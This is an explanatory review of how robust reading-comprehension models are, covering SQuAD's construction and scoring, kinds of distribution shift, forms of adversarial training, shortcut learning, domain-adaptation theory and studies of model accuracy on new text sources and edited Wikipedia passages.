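# Robustness of reading-comprehension models: benchmark scores, adversarial training and performance in use

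## Reading-comprehension benchmarks and what it means for the data to shift

A reading-comprehension model answers questions using a passage supplied with them. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of passages and questions with answers that people have marked as correct. The best known is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which dates from 2016. By 2018 the leading models matched SQuAD's reference answers word for word more often than the people used as the human baseline did.

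The models with those high scores lose accuracy when the text comes from a new source (where people lose far less), when the question is worded differently, or when the passage contains a misleading sentence. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy through such changes. One way to try to improve robustness is adversarial training, which trains a model on examples chosen or altered to be hard for it. The claim at issue is that reading-comprehension models made more robust by adversarial training also work better in real applications.

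### The task and its forms

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a passage about the weather, which defines precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the relevant words and then see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location.

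In this form of the task, the model marks a span of the passage. It computes the probability that the answer starts at each word and the probability that it ends there, then picks the best pair of positions. Other benchmarks are multiple-choice. RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese middle and high school students, has four options per question. Some benchmarks include questions that the passage does not answer, and the model has to recognise them and abstain. In the free-text form, the model composes its own answer. *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), a survey of the field, also includes yes-or-no judgments and lists in this form. Surveys usually add the cloze test, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. Much of the research on robustness concerns span marking, probably in part because a marked span is easy to check.

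### The making of SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 articles from the 10,000 in the English Wikipedia that rank highest by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They split the articles into paragraphs and discarded the short ones. They paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to spend about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting each answer in the text. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers. For the questions set aside for tuning and testing, other workers marked at least two more answers each, so that a model's answer can match any of several references.

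The people who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the answers, whereas people usually ask a search engine or a help desk because they don't know the answer.

In SQuAD 1.1, the standard version of this dataset, every question is supposed to have an answer in its passage. A model can therefore do well by picking the span that looks most closely related to the question, without checking that the passage supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, saw this as a root cause of the models' weaknesses, and they built SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that have no answer. The workers who wrote these questions had to refer to things in the paragraph and make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and also the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. "What was the name of the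 1937 treaty?" has no answer there, but the name of the Act looks like one. The researchers inspected 100 of the new questions by hand and found that 93% were unanswerable as intended, so the dataset contains some noise.

### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard. Both compare the model's answer with the reference answers after a trivial clean-up that drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's answer is then identical to one of the references. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For a single answer, precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

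F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "the Grand Canal" and the model answers "Grand Canal in Venice". Scoring ignores "the", so the reference has two words and the answer has four. Two of the answer's four words are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both of the reference's words are in the answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. EM is 0, though few people would call the answer wrong. If a question has several references, the best match counts. A model's F1 on a benchmark is its average over all questions.

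F1 measures word overlap regardless of meaning, so the answer "not guilty" scores 67 when the reference is "guilty". A correct answer inside a full sentence can also score low. If the reference is "Grand Canal" and the reply contains it among twelve words, precision is 2/12 and F1 drops to 29. This makes it hard to compare a model that marks spans with one that writes sentences. On the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, abstaining gets full marks and any other reply gets zero. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9.

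The 2018 results show how much one added requirement can lower a model's score. A strong model of the time scored an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, but the same design scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0 after training on it. People scored 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 and 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0.

The human score for SQuAD 1.1 is based on one crowdworker's answer per question, with a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it probably underestimates what people can do. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues answered about 1,000 SQuAD questions themselves, after practising on 500 others. They reached an F1 of 95.1, which XLNet, the best model in their collection, also scored on the benchmark. XLNet had therefore passed the crowdworkers but only matched the researchers.

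### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a model's training or benchmark score and the data it now meets. Let x stand for a passage with its question and y for the correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor describes which passages and questions appear, and the second describes what counts as a correct answer to each question. Under covariate shift, only the first factor changes. A move from encyclopedia articles to product reviews is ideally a covariate shift, because the inputs look different but the rules for a correct answer stay the same.

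The second factor can change as well, and then the same input has a different correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, gives the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. (The review's name for this is "label shift", a term that other writers, such as those of *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), keep for a change in how common each answer is.)

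In reading comprehension, what counts as correct often changes in mundane ways. Rajpurkar and colleagues found in 2016 that people disagreed on SQuAD answers mostly over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". If the makers of a new dataset mark longer answer spans, a model trained on SQuAD loses points there even if its comprehension is no worse. Harder training questions would not fix this, because the model hasn't learned the new convention. Human scores suggest how large such effects can be. Miller and colleagues note that human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD 1.1 and NewsQA, a similar benchmark built on news articles.

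Research papers seldom make this distinction. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that most work on language tasks proceeds as if every question had one right answer and every shift were a covariate shift, and that neither is true in general. They add that nobody can train a robust model without some assumption about what stays fixed.

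The source of a shift also matters. A natural shift arises without anyone trying to make the model fail, as when newspaper articles replace Wikipedia articles. A stress test is a test set altered or written to expose one kind of failure. Robin Jia and Percy Liang published the best-known example in 2017. Their program ends each passage with an extra sentence that resembles the question but does not contradict the right answer. This is also a covariate shift, since the right answer stays the same.

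In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made nearly the same distinction for images, separating unmodified photographs from those altered to test robustness. Across 204 image models, they found that robustness to altered photographs often brought little or no robustness on unmodified ones. Text may behave differently, but a model that does well on a stress test cannot be assumed to do well on natural text.

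The size of a drop in accuracy can also mislead. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that goes from 80% accuracy on the original test to 75% on shifted data, and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second model loses more accuracy but is still right more often on the shifted data. They therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's score on the original benchmark predicts. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many ordinary models. A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests, which would not benefit a user.

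### Three procedures called adversarial training

Perturbation training slightly shifts the numerical representations of words in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model on the original and shifted versions together. Generated adversarial examples are training texts that a program has altered, for instance by adding a misleading sentence or rewording the question. Human adversarial data are questions written by people who see a model's answers and try to make it fail, while standard data come from people who write questions without trying to fool a model.

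These procedures have little in common beyond the name. Perturbation training changes the representations of words without anyone writing or editing text. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, replace the word representations x with x + εg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the error (the direction of its steepest increase) and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The result generally doesn't correspond to any readable sentence. In human adversarial data, people write every question, and the questions depend on which model they were trying to fool. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 fall in between. Workers wrote them to mislead, and the 2018 paper describes them as adversarial, but the workers didn't see a model's answers as they wrote.

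The results of adversarial training also differ, so a claim that it "works" is uninformative unless it specifies the procedure and the test. Yang and colleagues found that perturbation training raised ordinary benchmark scores but helped little against artificial adversarial examples. Rajpurkar and colleagues remarked in 2018 that models trained on texts like Jia and Liang's are not easily fooled by Jia and Liang's method. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on human adversarial data usually helped on other questions written to fool a model but hurt on a varied collection of out-of-domain datasets, which played no part in the training.

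### Language models that answer from documents

Few people now use a model that only marks spans. Users instead put questions to large language models, which write free text, and either supply a document or let the system search for one. In the second case, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) mentions two medical examples, Almanac and Clinfo.ai, which search the PubMed database of biomedical papers and answer clinical questions with a summary and citations.

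The answering step in such a system is free-text reading comprehension with added difficulties. The search can return the wrong document, so passages without the answer are common in ordinary use, not just in a benchmark designed to include them. The model may also answer from knowledge it learned in training when the document doesn't contain the answer or gives a different one.

The controlled studies of adversarial training predate the systems in use in 2026, and most used smaller models from 2017 to 2022. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, worked with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which need further training on a task before they can do it, and some of their training sets held only about 11,300 questions. Such studies show how each procedure affected models of that kind, but it takes separate evidence to show that a far larger language model would respond in the same way.

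That evidence is harder to collect than it used to be. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that the training data of large models is often not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a supposedly new test passage was in it. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and its development questions and answers have been public for about ten years. A current model may score well on those questions because it uses the passage or because the questions were in its training data.

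## Why training on harder questions might help in use, and why it might not

Training on harder questions might help because models may get many benchmark questions right without doing much reading. They may instead use a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most questions in a dataset but relies on a regularity that may not hold elsewhere. One shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take the answer from it. If the shortcut fails on only a few benchmark questions, a model that relies on it loses almost no accuracy. Training on more questions where the shortcut fails should push the model towards something closer to reading, which should also work better on the questions that users ask.

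### Evidence that models take shortcuts

An early study, *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018), replaced either the question or the passage with random material and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Sometimes they lost very little. In the Children's Book Test, a model sees twenty sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next one. One model picked the missing verb 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% with it. On Who-did-What, a set of news questions with about 3.5 candidate names each, one model design scored 52.2% without the question and 67.0% with the full input.

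Removing the question or the passage lowered scores much more on SQuAD. QANet, a leading model at the time, had an F1 of 79.1 on the normal data, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage. But this test cannot detect word matching, because a model needs both the question and the passage to match words between them.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) looked for that kind of shortcut in twelve datasets. One of their SQuAD examples asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, November 2014, so a model needs only the word "When" from the question to answer it. Even if the passage had several dates, a model could find the right sentence because it shares the most words with the question. Across SQuAD, the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for 76% of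 questions. BiDAF, a span-marking model from 2017, had an F1 of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. It scored 45.2 on the 16% of questions where neither the first two words of the question nor the most similar sentence revealed the answer.

The second group of questions may just be harder, so a gap like that does not prove that BiDAF used shortcuts. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test, building two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD items. In one pair of versions, the question was a paraphrase that shared few words with the answer sentence. The challenging version kept other names or dates of the right type in the passage, and the shortcut version dropped the sentences that contained them. They then varied the share of shortcut versions in the training data. BiDAF's F1 on challenging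 questions was 69 when it trained on challenging questions alone and 55 when 90% of its training questions had a shortcut, while its score on shortcut questions changed little. So the mix of training questions affects what a model learns.

BERT also learned shortcuts sooner, needing about 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90 on the shortcut versions and 350 on the challenging ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few that remain are not enough to make the model learn anything else. Their abstract mentions unsatisfactory performance in real-world applications, but all their measurements used altered SQuAD passages.

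### An invented case

To illustrate the argument, suppose a model can learn one of two rules, and training selects the one that answers more of the training questions correctly.

| Rule | Benchmark questions | Added hard questions | Questions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 95% | 0% | 70% |
| Reading the content | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training on benchmark questions alone selects the shortcut, and users get 70% accuracy. Now let a share *a* of the training set consist of hard questions on which the shortcut always fails. The shortcut's training accuracy drops to 0.95 × (1 − *a*), while reading stays at 0.90. Reading wins when

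0.95 × (1 − *a*) < 0.90, which means *a* > 1 − 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.053

If a little over 5% of the training questions are hard in the right way, accuracy in use rises from 70% to 90%, while the benchmark score falls from 95% to 90%. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark would think the new data had made the model worse.

Real models need shortcuts to fail on far more than 5% of their training questions. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share on which a shortcut fails. When the shortcut was to look for the answer in the first sentence, the model did equally well on questions where it worked and questions where it failed only when it failed on 70% of the training questions. For two shortcuts in the multiple-choice benchmark RACE, the figures were 80% and 90%. For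 word matching, and for picking the only phrase of the right type, a gap between the two kinds of question remained at almost every share.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty. Questions that share few words with their answer sentence are harder for any reader, so even a model with no shortcut would score lower on them. But the invented case also assumes, too optimistically, that a model adopts one rule or the other. Shinoda and colleagues found that models learn a mixture of shortcuts. They also found that RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but different pretraining, did better than BERT on questions where none of the three shortcuts worked, so pretraining matters too.

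Mixing hard questions with ordinary ones may also fail to help if the model can tell them apart, perhaps because a program put the misleading sentence in the same place every time. The model can then read only when a question looks like an added one and take the shortcut otherwise. With 10% hard questions, this policy gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 94.5% of the training questions right, against 90% for always reading. It scores higher than always reading at any share of hard questions below 100%. Users' questions look ordinary, so the model takes the shortcut and still gets 70% of them right.

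### Where the argument can fail

The added questions may defeat one shortcut but leave another intact. Suppose the invented model has a second shortcut that is right on 93% of benchmark questions, 93% of the hard ones and 75% of those in use. Once hard questions make up more than about 2% of the training set, the second shortcut is more accurate on that set than the first, and it is more accurate than reading whatever the share of hard questions. Accuracy in use then rises by five points instead of twenty. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports a worse outcome in image recognition, where reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

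The problem has not gone away with larger models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey on large language models, lists the interaction of several shortcuts as an open research question. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes a way to write training questions for systems that search for information in many steps. The questions are meant to block four kinds of shortcut at once. In one of them, the model answers from what it learned in earlier training and doesn't need the evidence. A model that relies on this shortcut would do well on questions about famous people but badly on questions about a user's own contract.

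Wrong labels are another danger, because the questions a model gets wrong include those with faulty reference answers. Suppose 5% of a batch have a wrong reference answer, and the model misses all of those and 20% of the rest. Then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or about 21%, of the questions it misses have a wrong reference answer. Sugawara and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset. In ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the passage did not reasonably support an answer for 30% of the hard questions, compared with 3% of the easy ones. In SQuAD, four of the 30 hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the 30 easy ones. The samples are small, and not every dataset showed the pattern.

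Scattered errors in the reference answers have a limited effect in the invented case. If reading the passage gives the reference answer to only 60% of the hard questions, the share needed rises from 5.3% to 7.7%. Errors that follow a pattern are worse because a model can learn the pattern. If the people who write the hard questions habitually mark answers that are too short, the model will learn to do the same.

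The questions may also be hard only for the model used to collect them. People who write questions against BERT find BERT's weak points, and a different model may not share them. If a newer model relies on a shortcut that gives the right answer on 95% of those questions, as it does on the rest, training on more of them will not remove the shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues note that earlier results with human adversarial data varied with both the model people wrote questions against and the model later trained on them.

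Finally, researchers usually have money for a fixed number of questions, so each hard question replaces one of the kind that most users ask. Shinoda and colleagues found that once a model scored about equally well on questions that a shortcut could answer and questions that it couldn't, adding more of the second kind lowered accuracy on the first. People who try to fool a model also write disproportionately many questions that need numerical reasoning.

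This assumes that the shortcut does badly in use. If it were right on 93% of users' questions instead of 70%, the same training would lower accuracy in use to 90%. The training data doesn't show whether the shortcut does well or badly in use.

### What no training method can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this last difficulty into a theorem. They consider a learner that gets labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use it. Every label is 0 or 1. They ask when any method can be sure of doing nearly as well in the new setting as the best rule in some given class, and they examine three assumptions:

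1. The inputs in the two settings are similar, in the sense that the rules in the class cannot tell them apart.
2. At least one rule in the class has a low error in both settings.
3. The correct label for a given input is the same in both settings, which is the covariate shift assumption.

Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the third cannot replace either of them.

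One of their constructions shows why. It uses closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The training data contain only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new setting contains only even-numbered points, which could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. In either case, no input changes its label, because no point occurs in both settings. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so whatever it predicts for the even points, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. In at least one case it is therefore wrong at least half the time, however many odd points it trains on.

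A user's passage and question almost never appear in the training data, so assuming that correct answers follow the same rules everywhere does little, by itself, to predict how a model will perform in use.

The paper also covers re-weighting, which gives some training examples more influence to match the new setting. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The learner must choose one cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only on the last tenth of the line. Now suppose all the inputs in the new setting come from that last tenth. If they have label 1, as in training, the 0.7 cut-off is always wrong, and re-weighting towards the last tenth corrects every error. If they have label 0, the 0.7 cut-off is always right, and re-weighting makes every prediction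 wrong. The learner has the same data in both cases, so the data can't show whether re-weighting will help. Adding hard questions also gives some examples more influence, and whether it helps likewise depends on facts about the new setting that the training labels don't contain.

The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not imply that training on hard questions usually fails. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorem also applies only to a learner with no labelled examples from the new setting. A companion paper, *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010), studies how to combine a small number of such examples with a large amount of other training data. Unlabelled examples help less. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions,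 the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

Adversarial training will help in use only if four conditions hold, none of which the training data can confirm. Users and the people who labelled the hard questions must agree on which answers are correct. The shortcuts that the hard questions defeat must be ones that reduce accuracy on users' questions. The model must be able to learn a rule that works on ordinary questions, hard questions and users' questions. The training set must also cover users' questions well enough for the model to apply that rule to them. A few hundred labelled questions from real users would test the second condition directly by showing how often the model fails before adversarial training, and on which questions.

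### Predictions that separate the two accounts

Training on hard questions may teach a model to read, or it may only teach it to handle hard questions of that kind. Scores on new hard questions made in the same way should rise in either case, so this result, the most commonly reported one, does not help to decide between the two explanations. A lower score on the original benchmark does not help either, since in the invented case the model scores lower on that benchmark but performs much better in use.

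Hard questions that differ from those used in training are a more informative test. If a model has learned to read, training against misleading sentences should also help it with reworded questions, and with misleading sentences in a different place or style. A sceptic expects the gain to shrink or disappear as the test questions become less like the training questions. Checking this requires test sets made independently of the people who designed the training. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) complained of a lack of public ones in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*.

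The accounts also differ on which models should benefit. If the questions expose a general weakness, training on them should improve models other than the one the writers set out to fool, including newer and stronger ones. If the questions exploit one model's quirks, the benefit should shrink when researchers train a different model on them.

The two accounts differ most directly on how well models will handle ordinary text from new sources. On the hopeful account, a model trained on hard questions will beat one trained on standard questions about the same passages, and most of its advantage will come from questions where the shortcut fails. On the sceptical account, there will be no difference, or a loss on ordinary questions will cancel the gain. Both models have to be trained on the same number of questions, because extra training data of almost any kind can raise a score. To support a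 claim about real applications, the test questions also have to come from people who wanted to know the answer.

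## Tests on new text: other sources, edited articles and other datasets

In 2020, Miller and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of how reading-comprehension models handle text from a new source. They repeated SQuAD's collection process on four kinds of text: Wikipedia again, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They kept the original instructions, web interface and time per task, adjusted pay only for inflation, and chose passages that matched SQuAD's in length. For the Wikipedia set, they drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD used, excluding any in its training and development sets, and took the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out.

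The researchers then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, exactly as submitted, and answered about 1,000 questions from each new set themselves.

| Source of the new passages | Questions | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for people (F1) | Gain per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
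| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

People's scores fell about as much on the new Wikipedia questions as on the Reddit and Amazon questions. The new questions may therefore be slightly harder or noisier than SQuAD's, whatever the source text. People score almost as well on Amazon reviews as on the new Wikipedia questions, while the average model scores about 16 points lower.

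### Where the drop comes from

A model's score can fall on a new test set for three reasons, and Miller and colleagues separate them with a simple identity. Let S be the original test set and D the whole population of questions that the same process could have produced, and let S′ and D′ be the new equivalents. In terms of F1, the drop is

F1(S) − F1(S′) = [F1(S) − F1(D)] + [F1(D) − F1(D′)] + [F1(D′) − F1(S′)]

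The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers choose between models partly by their test scores, so after years of competition the leading models may suit those test questions better than others of the same kind. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, the effect of the shift itself. The last is sampling error, the chance variation in which new questions the crowdworkers wrote. It is small here, with a typical 95% interval of ±0.6 points on the new Wikipedia set.

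The new Wikipedia set has almost no distribution gap by design, so a large drop on it would point to adaptivity. Models dropped by only 1.5 points on average, less than people did, and people had never competed on the old test set. In a plot of new scores against old ones, the models also lie close to a straight line. If competition had inflated the scores, the line would flatten out at the top, because later models would have kept gaining on the old questions without gaining on the new ones. The losses on Reddit and Amazon therefore come almost entirely from the change of text and any changes in the questions that result from it.

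Improvements on SQuAD carried over to other text. A version of BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon product reviews, while a large BERT model scored 92.7 and 80.8. The BERT model was therefore 15.5 points better on SQuAD and 24.6 points better on the reviews, which is evidence against the view that models only learned the quirks of SQuAD.

The better models still fell far short of people. XLNet matched the researchers on SQuAD at 95.1 but scored 81.7 on Amazon, where the researchers scored 92.1. The slopes above 1 also make the newer models look better than they are, because a model near the top of SQuAD has little left to gain there. In proportion, SQuAD understated the difficulty with product reviews most for XLNet, the model that did best on it. XLNet's shortfall from 100 grew 3.7-fold between SQuAD and Amazon, from 4.9 to 18.3. BERT's grew 2.6-fold, from 7.3 to 19.2, and BiDAF's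 roughly doubled, from 22.8 to 43.8.

A single model can also depart from the trend for no obvious reason. XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on New York Times articles, much more than a close variant of the same model. The loss remained after the researchers standardised punctuation and special characters. Exact match fell four times as far as F1, which suggests that XLNet mostly found the right place in the article but marked slightly wrong words, an error that would matter little to many users.

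It is unclear why questions about Reddit and Amazon text are so much harder than those about New York Times articles. Miller and colleagues checked the types of answer, the difference in sentence structure between question and answer, and the reasoning each question needs. In their hand-labelled samples of 192 questions, matching the question's wording to the passage required world knowledge for 8.3% of SQuAD questions, 20.3% of Reddit questions and 18.8% of Amazon questions. But re-weighting the models' scores to reflect such differences predicted only a small fraction of the actual drop. This is a problem for adversarial training, because it is hard to write questions that target an unidentified weakness.

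### Effective robustness across 350 models

Effective robustness takes its prediction from straight lines like these. If β(x) is the score on shifted data that the line gives for a SQuAD score of x, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

F1 on shifted data(*f*) − β(F1 on SQuAD(*f*))

Suppose ordinary models that score 85 on SQuAD score 70 on reviews, and those that score 90 on SQuAD score 77 on reviews. A new training method that raises a model's SQuAD score from 85 to 90 and its review score from 70 to 77 has an effective robustness of zero, though its users gain seven points on reviews. A method that leaves the SQuAD score at 85 and raises the review score from 70 to 74 has an effective robustness of four.

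Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the measure to over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). SQuAD was the reference, and fifteen other datasets supplied the shifted data. Except for some models that saw no examples, all learned the task from SQuAD's training set. Most were much less accurate on the other datasets, and for most of them the SQuAD score predicted the size of the drop. Three basic model architectures, further trained on SQuAD in the same way, showed the same relationship between accuracy on SQuAD and accuracy on the other datasets. Neither model size nor training only a small part of the model made a clear difference to effective robustness.

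Awadalla and colleagues also found no noticeable benefit on the shifted datasets from two training methods meant to improve robustness, FreeLB and RXF. FreeLB is a form of perturbation training, and RXF is a related method that adds random noise to the word representations. Neither adds questions or changes sentences, so the result is not direct evidence about training on generated adversarial examples or human adversarial data.

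If perturbation training raises a model's SQuAD score, as Yang and colleagues found for their method, the model should also do somewhat better on new text, as ordinary models with higher SQuAD scores do. Awadalla and colleagues rule out only a further gain specific to robustness training, at least at the precision of their comparison. They note that earlier tests of these methods hadn't looked at question answering, which may be why the methods had seemed more promising.

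Some models did score above the line. Models had higher effective robustness in zero-shot use or with in-context learning than after further training on SQuAD. In zero-shot use, a model gets the passage and the question with no training examples. With in-context learning, it also gets a few solved examples, but its parameters stay fixed. As GPT-family models were trained on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, their SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell.

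Part of this advantage may be an artefact. Training on SQuAD teaches a model where SQuAD's annotators tended to begin and end an answer, which raises its score on SQuAD but may not help elsewhere. A model that never learned these habits gets a lower SQuAD score, so the line predicts a lower score on the other datasets, which the model easily exceeds. The best in-context model in the study scored more than 10 points below the best SQuAD-trained model on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Switching to the in-context model would therefore have made little difference to a user working with new text.

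### The trouble with comparing existing datasets

Eleven of the fifteen shifted datasets come from a test collection built for a 2019 competition on reading comprehension outside the training domain. Entrants trained models on six datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers scored the models on twelve others. According to *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), many entries improved significantly on the organisers' baseline.

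The collection's variety makes it a good test of general ability but a poor way to find out what causes a drop in scores. Its datasets differ from SQuAD in the text, in who wrote the questions and why, and in the interface they used. SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google. RelationExtraction consists of questions that a program generated from a database of facts. DROP and HotpotQA both use Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, but DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic, and HotpotQA's often require combining information from several paragraphs. Because DROP's questions are of a new kind for a model trained on SQuAD, a low score on them tells us little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of text.

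Effective robustness partly addresses this problem. If a dataset's answer conventions lower every SQuAD-trained model's score by ten points, the fitted line shifts down by the same amount, and the comparison between models remains fair. But only the four test sets by Miller and colleagues were collected the same way as SQuAD. One of those uses Wikipedia again, and all models score nearly as well on it as on SQuAD, so only three of the fifteen datasets isolate the effect of the text's source. Awadalla and colleagues report similar trends on most of the datasets individually, so averaging over such a mixture is less likely to have hidden a real benefit.

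Miller and colleagues also ran entries from the 2019 competition on their own test sets. The best entry, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-trained model on Reddit and Amazon and scored well above the line. Many of the other entries had also trained on the additional datasets but showed little or no extra robustness. Training on varied questions can evidently help with a new source of text, but not reliably, and the comparison doesn't show what Delphi did differently.

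### When editors change the passage

Text in use also changes in smaller ways, as people revise it. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced benchmark passages with edited versions from Wikipedia's public revision histories and kept the questions the same. For SQuAD, an edited passage qualified if it still contained all the reference answers to at least one question.

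The effect on SQuAD was small. Sixteen BERT-type models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1, and between 0.4% and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. These are relative changes, so a 1% loss from an F1 of 90 is 0.9 points. The largest loss for any of the sixteen was 3.06%, on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 alone, and a slight gain on the unanswerable questions partly offset it. Wu and colleagues also ran language models on the same full sets, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The scores of these models changed by less than 1.4% in either direction, except for Falcon-7B, an older model, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

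The paper's more alarming numbers come from two smaller "challenge" sets of 234 and 442 questions. A program built them by searching for questions that at least one BERT-type model got right on one version of a passage and wrong on the other. It counted as "original" whichever version produced more such failures, so the "edited" passage can be the older of the two. On these sets GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% and from 80.1% to 75.1%. Other language models lost up to 28% of their original score. (For language models, an answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer.)

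An invented example shows the effect of this kind of selection. Suppose edits to the passages behind 1,000 questions turn 20 right answers into wrong ones and 15 wrong answers into right ones. The model's score falls by half a percentage point overall, but on a test set of only the 20 questions it newly gets wrong, its score falls from 100% to zero. GPT-4o got 17 fewer questions right on the smaller challenge set and 22 fewer on the larger. These losses are real, because the program didn't use GPT-4o when choosing questions, and they show that large language models share some of the weaknesses of much smaller models. But they don't measure how often an ordinary edit causes a wrong answer.

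Not all such failures were due to the models. Wu and colleagues gave annotators 210 edited passages on which a BERT-type model had answered incorrectly, and in 14% of them the annotators couldn't find the reference answer either.

The quality of an edit had little to do with whether it caused a failure. Tidying the prose could make a model answer wrongly, and vandalism sometimes led it to the right answer. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of cases where edits caused failures on answerable questions, compared with 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right. In one example, the passage lists notable graduates of the University of Chicago, and the question asks which of them was chief executive of Goldman Sachs. An editor had added more names, including a "former COO of Goldman Sachs", and two language models switched from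 the correct answer to the new name. The phrase misled them in the same way as the misleading sentences in a stress test, although it was not written for that purpose.

Wikipedia edits lowered scores more on other benchmarks, where examples were not selected because a model had failed on them. Wu and colleagues ran thirteen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on seven more datasets built on Wikipedia. The average relative loss was 3.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 8.6% on TyDi QA. It was between 11% and 13% on three sets of questions that people had written to fool a model, and 22.2% on DROP. The DROP figure may be less reliable because an edit that corrects a number can change the result of a calculation, so the old answer may be wrong even if it still appears in the passage. The annotators checked only SQuAD examples.

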